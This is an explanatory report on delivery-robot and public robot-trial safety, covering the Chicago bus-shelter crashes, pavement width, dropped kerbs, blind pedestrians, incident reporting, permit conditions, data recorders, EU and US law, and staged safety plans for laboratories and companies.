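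On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot crashed through the glass wall of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot did the same at another shelter. Nobody was hurt. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had all missed the glass at once. Coco blamed dull light and a remote operator who chose to steer through the shelter to get round a post. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports both explanations. In it, Vijay Kumar, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that winter dirt makes glass easier to detect and rain washes the dirt off. One of his students is working on an ultrasonic sensor to detect clean glass, since glass blocks sound.

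Serve changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters, while Coco retrained its operators and told them never to drive through one. Serve's fix is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. Closing every shelter on the map to all robots, including those driven by remote operators, would be better still.

The companies also defend the robots more generally. Kashani says that every robot trip is "one less trip a car has to make". That is true only if the order would otherwise have come by car, and on short trips a courier might have cycled or the customer might have walked. Serve's Yariel Diaz told Block Club Chicago that robot delivery is an option, not a mandate, but the people the robot passes don't get to choose.

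On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station rerouted at the same time and clogged a pavement. The company apologised and called it a deployment error, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that by late 2026 Serve had nonetheless added three South Side neighbourhoods and planned five more areas for 2027. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, and the council hasn't decided what to do.

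### Other cities, other answers

Santa Monica has a similar number of robots to Chicago, where about 100 were operating in spring 2026, but the official in charge in Santa Monica hears few complaints. The difference may be due to the pavements, the weather, the operator or how easy it is to complain. Chicago didn't create a category for robots on 311, its line for non-emergency reports, until December 2025, a year after Coco arrived. The incident form on Robertson's petition page had collected more than 1,000 entries by May 2026, but nobody has checked them, and most people who fill in a form on a petition page presumably want the robots gone. Complaint counts are therefore poor evidence of which city has the better robots.

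Toronto has banned robots from its pavements since 2021. A ban is easy to enforce and removes the danger, but it also takes away a service that most of the disabled people in Han and colleagues' interviews were interested in using.

Glendale considered a temporary ban but adopted a one-year pilot. Two operators may run 30 robots each once they have agreed on rules with the city, and the city can cancel for cause or for convenience with 30 days' notice. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that one council member who voted for the pilot wanted companies to respond faster when robots break down. The mayor, who had earlier described the stand-off between a robot and an elderly person, voted against the pilot.

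### What the public can find out about collisions

Very little collision data is public. In 2025 Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago over nearly 30,000 miles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. City officials review monthly reports from both companies, but in March 2026 Robertson was still asking the city to release its data on safety and access. Avride told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had no public figures for incidents or complaints in any of its cities. No American federal agency appears to collect such figures. The road safety agency says a slow robot on a pavement isn't a motor vehicle, so it leaves the matter to states and cities.

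Companies' safety claims depend on how they define their terms. After the March crash, Serve said its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. But a 33-year-old man says he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus the previous autumn and needed stitches and a tetanus injection. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. Coco said that in more than a million miles none of its robots had hit "a structure like this" before, which does not rule out collisions with other things.

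The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has entries for both shelter crashes. It relies mainly on published reports, so it tends to miss minor injuries, such as a bruised shin, that get less coverage than shattered glass caught on video.

### Wheelchairs and dropped kerbs

In the earlier example, a pavement needed at least 1.85 m of clear width for a wheelchair user to pass a 0.55 m robot without slowing down. A 2.5 m pavement with a café table taking up 0.8 m has only 1.7 m left, so an operator that measures from wall to kerb will send robots onto pavements that are too narrow.

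Robots also meet each other. In a Next City article that WSOC-TV republished, Camron Bridgford, who worked on a delivery-robot pilot in four cities, describes two robots in Miami that blocked each other until one backed out. If two robots pass side by side, with 0.1 m between them and another 0.1 m from the wall, a wheelchair user needs

1.2 + 2 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.5 m

of clear pavement. The dispatch software should therefore let only one robot at a time into any narrower stretch. That would also help to prevent clusters like the one in Chicago, whatever caused the rerouting.

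David Rodriguez, co-founder of the delivery company Robot.com, says that a robot shouldn't be on a pavement where it can't pass a wheelchair. He wouldn't give a minimum width, though, so a city can't check whether his robots comply.

Dropped kerbs matter even more, because a wheelchair user may have no other way off the road. In a 2019 essay for CityLab, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, described how a Starship robot stood on the dropped kerb while she was crossing towards it. She was still in the road when the traffic lights changed. The incident led the company to withdraw its robots briefly.

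Suppose a road is 12 m wide and pedestrians have 15 seconds to cross. Someone who needs the kerb ramps and travels at 1.2 m/s reaches the far side after 10 seconds. If a robot is blocking the ramp there, she needs another 10 seconds to go back but has only five left. A robot should therefore wait beside a ramp, never on it, and shouldn't start to cross unless the opposite ramp is free. If it breaks down on a ramp, the remote operator should move it off before trying to find out what went wrong.

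Robots need ramps too, so robot companies have a reason to want more built. Coco found that its robots and people with wheelchairs and pushchairs could not get on or off some blocks in Venice, Los Angeles, because of a lack of ramps. It told the local council office which three new ramps would help most, and the city built them. Robot.com recorded about 35,000 observations of pavement conditions in Washington and nearby Arlington in a year. Apart from the three ramps, cities don't appear to be using such data to make repairs.

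### Blind pedestrians

A white cane reaches about a metre ahead. Someone walking at 1.2 m/s has 0.8 seconds between touching a parked robot and walking into it, which is probably enough time to stop. If the robot is approaching at 1.5 m/s, that time falls to under 0.4 seconds. A blind person can't be expected to avoid a moving robot, so the robot has to stop well before the cane reaches it and make a quiet sound to let the person know it is there.

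A cane finds what is near the ground, so the robot's body should reach almost to the pavement and nothing should stick out higher up. Robertson says he received a report that a robot's safety flag had struck somebody. The flag helps sighted people notice a low robot, but it should be soft enough to bend when it touches a face.

Coco reports obstacles that its robots encounter, such as badly parked scooters, to BlindSquare, a navigation app for people with little or no sight. The app's users in Chicago and three other American cities can mark an obstacle as cleared. It would make sense for Coco to report its own broken-down robots too.

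### How long may a broken-down robot stay there?

The harm from a stalled robot depends on how many people arrive before someone moves it. Suppose it blocks the clear strip of a pavement that four people use each minute, and one in a hundred of them uses a wheelchair. In 30 minutes, 120 people reach the robot. If they arrive independently, the chance that at least one uses a wheelchair is about 70%. If the operator moves the robot after 5 minutes, the chance falls to about 18%.

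Rain and snow make it harder to rescue stuck robots, because many get stuck on the same day, when the streets are hardest to reach. An operator with one van for 50 robots may meet a 15-minute limit for reaching a stuck robot in June and miss it badly in January. The operator should either keep enough staff for a bad day or leave the robots indoors.

### Asking strangers for help

A passer-by is often the quickest person to free a robot. In *Peek into the `White-Box'*, the street trial mentioned earlier in which hidden operators made a robot appear to need help, the researchers built the encounter around a "peephole" that let people learn what the robot was unsure about and choose to help, without the robot stopping anyone to ask. They concluded that involving bystanders could solve practical problems and make people more accepting of imperfect robots. This is plausible, but they based it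 on interviews with people who had helped.

HitchBOT, a Canadian social experiment, was a harsher test because the robot depended on strangers for lifts. Most of the strangers it met were kind. It crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before one person ended the trip by beheading it in Philadelphia in 2015 (PhillyVoice, *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks*, 2026).

Showing uncertainty is useful when it tells people something they can act on. The message "My wheel is stuck" lets someone decide whether to help, whereas a sad face only makes them feel guilty for walking on. A robot also shouldn't ask strangers to make safety decisions for it. Someone asked whether the road is clear may misjudge the robot's speed, and will feel responsible if a car hits it.

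Occasionally helping a robot is an ordinary kindness, like holding a door, but it becomes unpaid labour when the operator relies on it. If each of a company's 100 robots needs a one-minute push from a passer-by every day, the public does about 600 hours of work a year that the company would otherwise have to pay for. The people in Tallinn chose to free robots from the snow, but snow there is predictable, so a company that sends robots out in it without enough staff to free them is relying on that help.

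A good test of the service is whether it would still work if nobody stopped to help a stuck robot. The robot should call its operator first and tell people that staff are coming, so that nobody has to help. The company should also record each time a member of the public frees a robot, and treat it as a fault that needs fixing. Nobody should have to lift the machine. Avride's robot weighs almost 150 pounds (68 kg) when empty, and a passer-by who strains their back lifting it cannot claim compensation from an employer.

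### Kicks, canals and cameras

Some people hinder or damage robots instead of helping them. Chicago's records for 2025 include a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots that somebody flipped over, one during a delivery. MyJoyOnline mentions vandalism in Sheffield. Such acts are not always vandalism, though, as Gordon-Washington kicked a robot because it had just hit her.

Makers can protect a robot by making it heavy and hard to tip, as Avride has, but a heavy robot also hits harder and is more difficult to push off someone's foot. Avride's robot costs about $10,000, so the company has a financial reason to protect it, and a city has to make sure that this protection doesn't put the people around the robot at greater risk.

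Cameras also deter vandals. Robot companies have given footage to the police, according to an earlier article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That footage also shows other people on the street. Avride says that its cameras blur faces automatically and that it gathers no personal data. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reports that two class actions accuse the companies of illegally collecting biometric information. These are allegations, but an operator can avoid much of the dispute by keeping only the minute or two of footage around a collision or attack and deleting the rest the same day.

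The surest way to reduce hostility may be to stop giving people reasons for it. People are probably more likely to attack a robot that has forced them off the pavement every morning for a month than one that waits for them. No study seems to have tested this, but an operator could easily do so by comparing attacks before and after it changes how its robots yield.

### When a robot touches someone in a crowd

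Some developers argue that contact is unavoidable in a dense crowd and that robots must be designed for it. The spacing between people supports this argument. At two people per square metre, the centres of neighbouring people are about 0.7 m apart on average. If each person is 0.5 m wide, the gaps between them are about 0.2 m. A robot 0.55 m wide therefore can't move without touching somebody or making them step aside, and people will walk into it even if it stands still.

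A delivery robot has to be safe to bump into, because it may end up in a crowd that wasn't there when it set off. A train, for example, can empty onto a quiet pavement in a minute. Cities should still close stadium exits and festival streets to robots at busy times, since deliveries can wait or take another street.

The earlier spring model shows how much speed matters. Suppose a 68 kg robot with a soft cover (5,000 N/m) hits a 75 kg adult.

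| Speed | Peak force | How far the cover must compress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph (2.2 m/s), Avride's top speed | 940 N | 19 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 210 N | 4 cm |

No delivery robot has 19 cm of padding, so the real force at full speed would be higher. At 0.5 m/s, a cover of practical thickness provides enough padding. A robot that detects a crowd should therefore slow to 0.5 m/s or less, and its cover should reach low enough that a foot can't slip under the wheels.

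Avride said that its robot had "minor contact" with Gordon-Washington while completing a turn. A robot that touches someone should cancel its manoeuvre and stop, wait until the person has moved away, and only then plan a new path. If it is trapping the person, it should release them first.

Designing robots for contact with people could make companies careless about causing it. To prevent that, the operator should log each touch and report it as an incident, even if the robot has a soft cover.

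### Conditions for a permit

A city can turn most of this into conditions for using its pavements, and the owner of a station or museum can put the same conditions in a contract. The figures below are illustrative.

| Condition | Possible rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and contact | Robot's number and a phone number on every side, in characters 4 cm high; a person answers within a minute | Test calls |
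| Yielding | Nobody has to leave the pavement, back up or wait for a robot | City staff film a sample of encounters |
| Recovery | Off a ramp or the clear strip within 5 minutes, collected within 30 | Robot logs compared with the times of complaints |
| No-go areas | Bus shelters, pavements that are too narrow, emergency exits, the space in front of lifts and accessible toilets | Location data |
| Incident data | Every contact, fall and blocked ramp reported within 24 hours and published monthly | Comparison with public complaints |
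| Fleet size | More robots only after the current fleet meets its targets | All of the above |

Characters 4 cm high are more than five times the smallest size that someone with normal sight can read from 5 m, so many people with poor sight could read them too. A name also helps, because a shaken person will remember "Nasir" more easily than a serial number. But after Nasir shattered the glass of a bus shelter, Serve ran an advertisement at the repaired shelter in which the robot apologised and promised to do better, the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026) reports. Only Serve can keep that promise, so the name on the robot's side should lead people to the company.

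Incident reports are only useful if they are fairly complete, and a city can estimate how complete they are. Suppose the operator reports 20 incidents in a month, the public reports 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The operator has recorded 6 of the public's 30, or a fifth. If its 20 reports are also a fifth of all incidents, the total is about 100, although the two lists contain only 44. The method works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents are probably more likely to be on both, which would make the true total higher than 100.

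Cities can use fees and fines to support their rules. West Hollywood receives $4 per robot per day from advertising, charges annual fees, and fines operators for violating disability law or running robots outside the permitted areas. The proceeds, which a city report estimated at $40,000 to $80,000 a year, go to accessibility improvements. The daily payment is the same however a robot behaves, so only the fines give operators a reason to improve. Fining every reported incident would encourage operators to report fewer, so the largest penalties should be for incidents they hid.

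A permit also has to specify how well the robots must perform for the company to keep it. Pennsylvania can suspend a company that breaks the reporting rules and revoke its authorisation if its robots can't operate safely. Walter Burnett, the alderman for the ward where Serve's robot hit the shelter, said he would consider how well the companies comply with safety protocols before deciding whether robots may stay after the pilot. He was right to take compliance into account, but without published targets the companies can't know what they have to achieve, and residents can't tell whether they have achieved it.

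## What can researchers and companies adopt now?

A permit specifies what a company's robots have to achieve, but not how to manage a robot when it first starts work in a busy building. Researchers mostly learn that by making mistakes, which they seldom publish. A team can adopt several useful practices without waiting for a regulator, and the easiest is a list of things to prepare.

### A checklist for public trials

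*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) sorts 48 topics by trial phase and by whether they concern the robot, the people in the study or the public place.

| | Robot | Human | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Choice of site and robot; programming; site visits; safe transport there; maps and other advance information; laboratory tests; accessible features; tests on site; charging and other equipment | Consent and compensation; data protection plan; data storage plan; study materials; study procedure; recording equipment; team training; support plan for researchers | Approval from the site's managers; access to power and internet; accessibility plan; announcement to the public |
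| During | Staff to look after the robot; resetting between sessions; notes on changes; maintenance; checks for new faults | Help for members of the public; support for researchers; data protection signs; supply of study materials; notes on the trial; checks that recording works; adjustments to the study | Contact with people at the site; risk management; continued access and safety; information for passers-by |
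| After | Transport back; removal of equipment | Return of recording equipment; payment or thanks; first impressions; long-term data storage; data processing, such as blurring faces | Clean-up; follow-up with local authorities; follow-up with infrastructure providers; results for the public |

Each topic is a card on a website, with practical tasks on the back. The tasks on the site visit card include going at the time of day when the trial will run, trying the Wi-Fi in several places, and looking for gutters, stairs and tactile paving that could stop the robot. Users can edit the cards and download their own version.

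The researchers had a combined 42 years of experience with public trials. They first listed the steps they had taken, or wished they had taken, and moved the details to the backs of cards when the list became too long to use. Six experts then explored the checklist on screen during hour-long interviews. Most of their suggestions were additions, but one disagreement affected the structure. Some researchers choose a robot and then look for a site, while one expert visits the site first and lets it influence the choice of robot. The cards within each cell therefore no longer imply a fixed order.

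Sydney Thompson, a member of the team, used the finished checklist for a trial in a university rotunda in 2025. It helped Thompson anticipate the building managers' questions and write guides so that the robot's handlers could fix simple faults on their own. But the rotunda was busier than expected, so the robot moved more, and nobody had tested it among so many people. After several hours a motor overheated, and the team had to let it cool before restarting the robot.

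A short test could have missed this fault even in a full crowd. Suppose a motor working hard eventually runs 60°C above room temperature, and gets 63% of the way there in the first hour. It would be 17°C warmer than the room after a 20-minute test, but 57°C warmer after three hours. A team should therefore run a test as busy and as long as the hardest shift it plans. Liang and colleagues want the checklist to improve through additions like this, so the team could add the task to the card on site tests.

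Nobody has measured whether the checklist makes trials safer. Suppose one trial in five has to stop for a safety reason, and the checklist halves that rate. Researchers would need about 200 trials with the checklist and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than one laboratory will run. The six experts found the checklist compelling, but they judged it on a screen, and the team had not yet consulted anyone with a perspective from the global south. The paper also sets no thresholds for stopping a trial. Because it is about research trials, companies will find little in it about complaints, software updates or years of wear. The checklist is still worth an afternoon of a team's time, since it is easy to forget the charger or block a fire exit, and a reminder takes almost no effort.

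### What a recorder should store

When a robot bumps into someone and drives on, its operator needs to know what the robot detected and did. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight data recorder. They call it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without such a recorder.

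In their format, one record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. Another gives the dates of the oldest and newest data. The rest can hold sensor readings, camera frames, sound, text commands, the robot's decisions with reasons, the movement the software commanded from each motor, and the movement that followed. An investigator can use those last two to narrow down the cause. If the software commanded a stop and the wheels kept turning, the brakes or motors are suspect. If it never commanded a stop, the investigator can check whether the sensors detected anybody.

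Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's driving. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot would break this rule if it answered "Why did you just do that?" by reading its own recorder. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate copy of the robot's decisions for answering such questions.

The draft needs additions before a delivery company could rely on it. It requires little in the operational records except the robot's time and a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage to the data, so a robot could comply and still store nothing useful about a collision. The draft has no dedicated field for a laser scanner, the software version or whether a person was driving remotely, although manufacturers can define their own fields. The checksum also gives little protection against tampering, because anyone who alters a record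 could calculate a new one. A company could guard against this by sending a copy of the data to an outside body after every injury.

When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The pedestrian in Philadelphia needed half a day just to find out where to report a robot, so a pavement robot should keep its data for weeks at least.

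*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open how much to record, how often, and how to protect people's privacy. Storage is only a problem for video. Ten numeric records a second, at 500 bytes each, add up to 180 MB in a ten-hour day, so a 128 GB memory card would hold almost two years of them. Continuous video at 2 megabits a second would fill the same card in two weeks. The robot should keep the numeric records for a year or more but save video only from around each event, which also protects the privacy of passers-by.

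### Near misses and who investigates them

Software can automatically flag many events, such as hard braking near a person, a touch on the cover, a sudden tilt or a long stop on a ramp. It would probably miss a case like the earlier one, where a wheelchair user had to leave the pavement, so staff and the public need an easy way to report what they saw. A useful report covers what happened, what could have happened, who had to act to prevent it, and what the team changed afterwards.

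Suppose a company's 500 robots each have 50 encounters a day, and one encounter in a thousand is a near miss. That makes 25 near misses a day, which one person can review in about four hours at ten minutes each. If the software also raises four false alarms for every real event, reviewing takes 21 hours a day, or about three full-time jobs. Better filtering would save money, but the company should check a sample of what the filter discards.

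A laboratory with 2,000 encounters in a two-week trial would expect about two near misses. That is too few to reveal a pattern, so laboratories should pool their reports.

People won't report their own mistakes if their manager punishes them for it. American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976, and NASA has no power to fine them. A robot company could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest report, and have someone outside the operations team remove names from the reports.

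A team can investigate its own near misses, but someone from outside should lead the investigation when the robot has hurt a person, because the developers may defend their design. *Robot Accident Investigation* offers a draft framework for such investigations. Robots have no dedicated agency like those that investigate air accidents, so a laboratory could ask its university's safety office to lead. A company could choose an outside engineer in advance and agree to let the engineer get data directly from the robot's recorder.

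IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2021, helps a team decide what different people should be able to find out about a robot. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the standard defines testable levels of transparency for five groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A team can use the levels to assess an existing robot or to set requirements for a new one. Working through the groups separately makes a team less likely to forget one. For example, a good data recorder meets investigators' needs, but a bystander still can't tell who runs the robot or whether it is filming. A high level means only that people can find out how the robot works, so a dangerous robot could still reach it.

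### Legal duties and their dates

Some of these practices are becoming compulsory in the European Union.

| Law | Applies from | What it means for robots |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No seriously harmful manipulation of users |
| AI Act, disclosure | 2 August 2026 | A robot that converses must normally make clear that it uses AI, unless that is obvious |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Injured people can claim for defects without proving negligence |
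| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, safe design, logs and documentation |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed uses, such as some biometric identification |
| AI Act, high-risk products; new AI rules for machinery | 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI that performs safety functions |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation matters most to developers. Its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years, give their contact details and tell the authorities immediately if a machine presents a risk. Autonomous machines must keep data on the decisions of their safety software for one year. Manufacturers must also log the safety software versions they upload and keep the log for five years. Both records are kept to prove compliance to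 the authorities, so these rules give an injured person no right to see them.

The regulation also bars autonomous machines from acting outside their defined task and movement space. Heute's *Mähroboter* ("Robot mowers"), from Austria, gives the example of a mower that must not start mowing the pavement as well. If a safety function relies on machine learning and can change its own behaviour, an outside body has to assess it. That gives companies another reason to keep learned software out of the safety layer.

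Robots that manufacturers supplied before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale, but any robot first supplied after that date must meet the new rules, even if the model is old. Many household appliances, probably including most robot vacuum cleaners, are exempt because electrical or radio rules cover them. Research machines built for temporary use in laboratories are also exempt. That exemption may not cover a trial in a public library, and anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as its manufacturer, so a university should get legal advice before it runs such a trial.

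The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act so that its requirements for high-risk AI systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

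Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a two-year gap. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show why. EUROGIP answers that the amendment is meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, though the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The gap is real for matters such as training data quality. It is smaller for the forklift, because the Machinery Regulation will already require a record in many such cases, although the driver may never see it.

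Moving machinery out of the AI Act also adds less delay than the objection implies, since the amendment postponed the same duties for other products to August 2028. The greater danger is that the Commission misses its deadline, because the AI Act's duties would not apply to machines in the meantime.

The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, gives companies a financial reason to record what their robots do. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect in a later update that it controls.

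The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and most service robots other than medical devices need no federal safety approval before sale. A company that sells consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. This rule covers a humanoid sold to households, but probably not a delivery robot that a company runs itself. Companies that run delivery robots mainly have to follow state law and city permits, and people injured by the robots can sue under state law.

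### A plan for a five-person laboratory

The two plans below combine practices from different sources, and nobody has tested either plan as a whole. The costs and thresholds are illustrative. The steps are in order of priority, starting with cheap ones that prevent serious injuries, although a team will do some of them at the same time.

Suppose five researchers want to run a small wheeled robot in a public library for ten days.

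| Step | Cost | Owner | Output | Halt the trial if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the speed, and test the stop button every morning | 1 day, then 10 minutes a day | Hardware engineer | Signed list of stopping distances | A stop fails or takes 10% further than on the first day |
| Visit at the busiest hour and write down the operating conditions | 1 day | Lead researcher | One page of permitted places, hours and crowds | The library goes outside those conditions |
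| Ask staff and at least three disabled visitors where the robot could get in the way | 3 days, plus payment | User researcher | Map of no-go areas and a rule for yielding | The robot blocks an exit, lift or toilet, or makes someone turn back |
| Log near misses and discuss them each evening | 30 minutes a day | Robot handler | One line per event, with the change made | The robot hits someone, or the same near miss happens twice |
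| Rehearse for a full day with a crowd of volunteers | 5 days of staff time | Hardware engineer | List of faults, with motor temperatures | A part exceeds its temperature limit |
| Install a recorder | 5 days | Software engineer | Replay of a staged collision | The recorder fails |
| Publish what went wrong | 2 days | Lead researcher | Public report and additions to the checklist | The report is late, in which case the next trial waits |

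This comes to about 18 days of work, or fewer than four days per person. If the team can't spare that, it should shorten the trial before it drops the first three steps. It could also run the robot only while the handler walks beside it.

Any of the five should be able to stop the trial without giving a reason. Restarting it should require the agreement of someone who doesn't need the results, such as the library's manager, because a researcher with a close deadline will struggle to judge impartially whether an overheated motor matters.

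### A plan for a company with 500 robots

The company has more money than researchers do, but it is more likely to hurt someone because its robots encounter people thousands of times a day. The plan assumes that the robots have already passed their safety tests. If a robot could seriously injure someone at its normal speed, the company should redesign it before doing anything else, whatever that costs.

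| Step | Cost | Owner | Output | Halt if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give named people the power to stop the fleet at any hour | A decision and a rota | Chief executive | Written authority and a drill twice a year | Nobody on the rota answers within ten minutes |
| Lower speeds and close dangerous places on the map | Slower deliveries | Head of safety | Speed and access map for every site | A robot enters a closed area |
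| Send each update to 5 robots, then 50, then all | About two weeks' delay | Head of software | Near-miss rates for the old and new versions | The update injures someone or clearly raises the rate |
| Answer the public's calls and review near misses | Three or four staff | Head of safety | Daily list of causes and repairs | A near miss recurs after its repair |
| Keep enough recovery crews for a bad day | Vans and staff in every city | Local manager | Record of recovery times | Crews miss their time limit two days running, or a storm is coming |
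| Put recorders in every robot | Hardware and several months' work | Head of hardware | Tested replay for each model | A robot's recorder fails, in which case that robot stays in |
| Pay an outside investigator and publish the findings | A yearly contract | Board of directors | Public report on injuries and near misses | The cause of a serious injury remains unknown |

A halt doesn't always need to cover all 500 robots. A blocked ramp may justify closing one street to robots, while an unexplained brake failure should stop every robot of that model.

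The steps in an update reveal different faults. Five robots that each have 50 encounters a day have 1,750 in a week and would normally have about two near misses, so the company would probably not notice if the new version doubled the rate. With 50 robots, it would expect about 18 near misses from the old version and 35 from one that was twice as bad, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Even 50 robots may not reveal a fault that appears only when many robots act together, like the ones that clogged a pavement in Chicago. The company should simulate those cases and update the last 450 robots in stages.

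### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Even small companies should be able to afford these practices. If three reviewers and a head of safety cost $400,000 a year, and 500 robots each make ten deliveries a day, the staff add about 22 cents to the cost of each delivery. The same staff would cost a company with five robots far more per delivery, but it would have only about one near miss to review every four days, so its founder could do the reviews.

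Academic researchers have less to gain from reporting failures. Liang and colleagues point out that publication doesn't reward negative results or lessons learned, so groups repeat each other's mistakes. Their website helps a little, because anyone can suggest an addition without writing a paper. Funders and conferences could do more by requiring a page on faults and near misses for every public trial. Reviewers would then have to treat a long list as a sign of careful recording, or researchers would leave incidents out.

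Competition also discourages companies from publishing their near misses, because the first to do so will look more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing. Companies could send their reports to a neutral body that publishes only combined figures, but then buyers and cities couldn't compare the companies. It would be better for cities to require the same report from every company, with rates per thousand encounters so that a large fleet doesn't look worse just because of its size.

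Many standards also cost money to read. One ISO standard can cost more than 100 Swiss francs, and a robot may need several. IEEE has made 7001 free, and the draft for the ethical black box is an open standard. In 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law, though that hasn't made them all free. A university laboratory can often read paid standards through its library. The price is a nuisance for small teams, but understanding a standard and testing a robot against it take far more time and money than buying it.

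The most serious objection to the checklist is that it could become box-ticking, and studies of surgical checklists offer evidence on this. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that after eight hospitals in eight cities introduced a 19-item checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that after 101 hospitals adopted checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance, and complications barely changed.

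Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes may have contributed to the first result. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths, which left less room for improvement. But some surgical teams in Ontario may have completed the form without changing what they did, and a robot team could easily do the same.

A team can make it harder to tick boxes without doing the checks by choosing items that require an action and a result. For example, it could replace "safety checked", which takes a second to tick, with "press the stop button at full speed and write down the distance", which takes a few minutes and can reveal a worn brake. A manager can also test the morning check by covering a sensor before the robot goes out, with someone standing by to stop it. If the team still ticks every box and sends the robot out, the manager will know that the form isn't protecting anyone.
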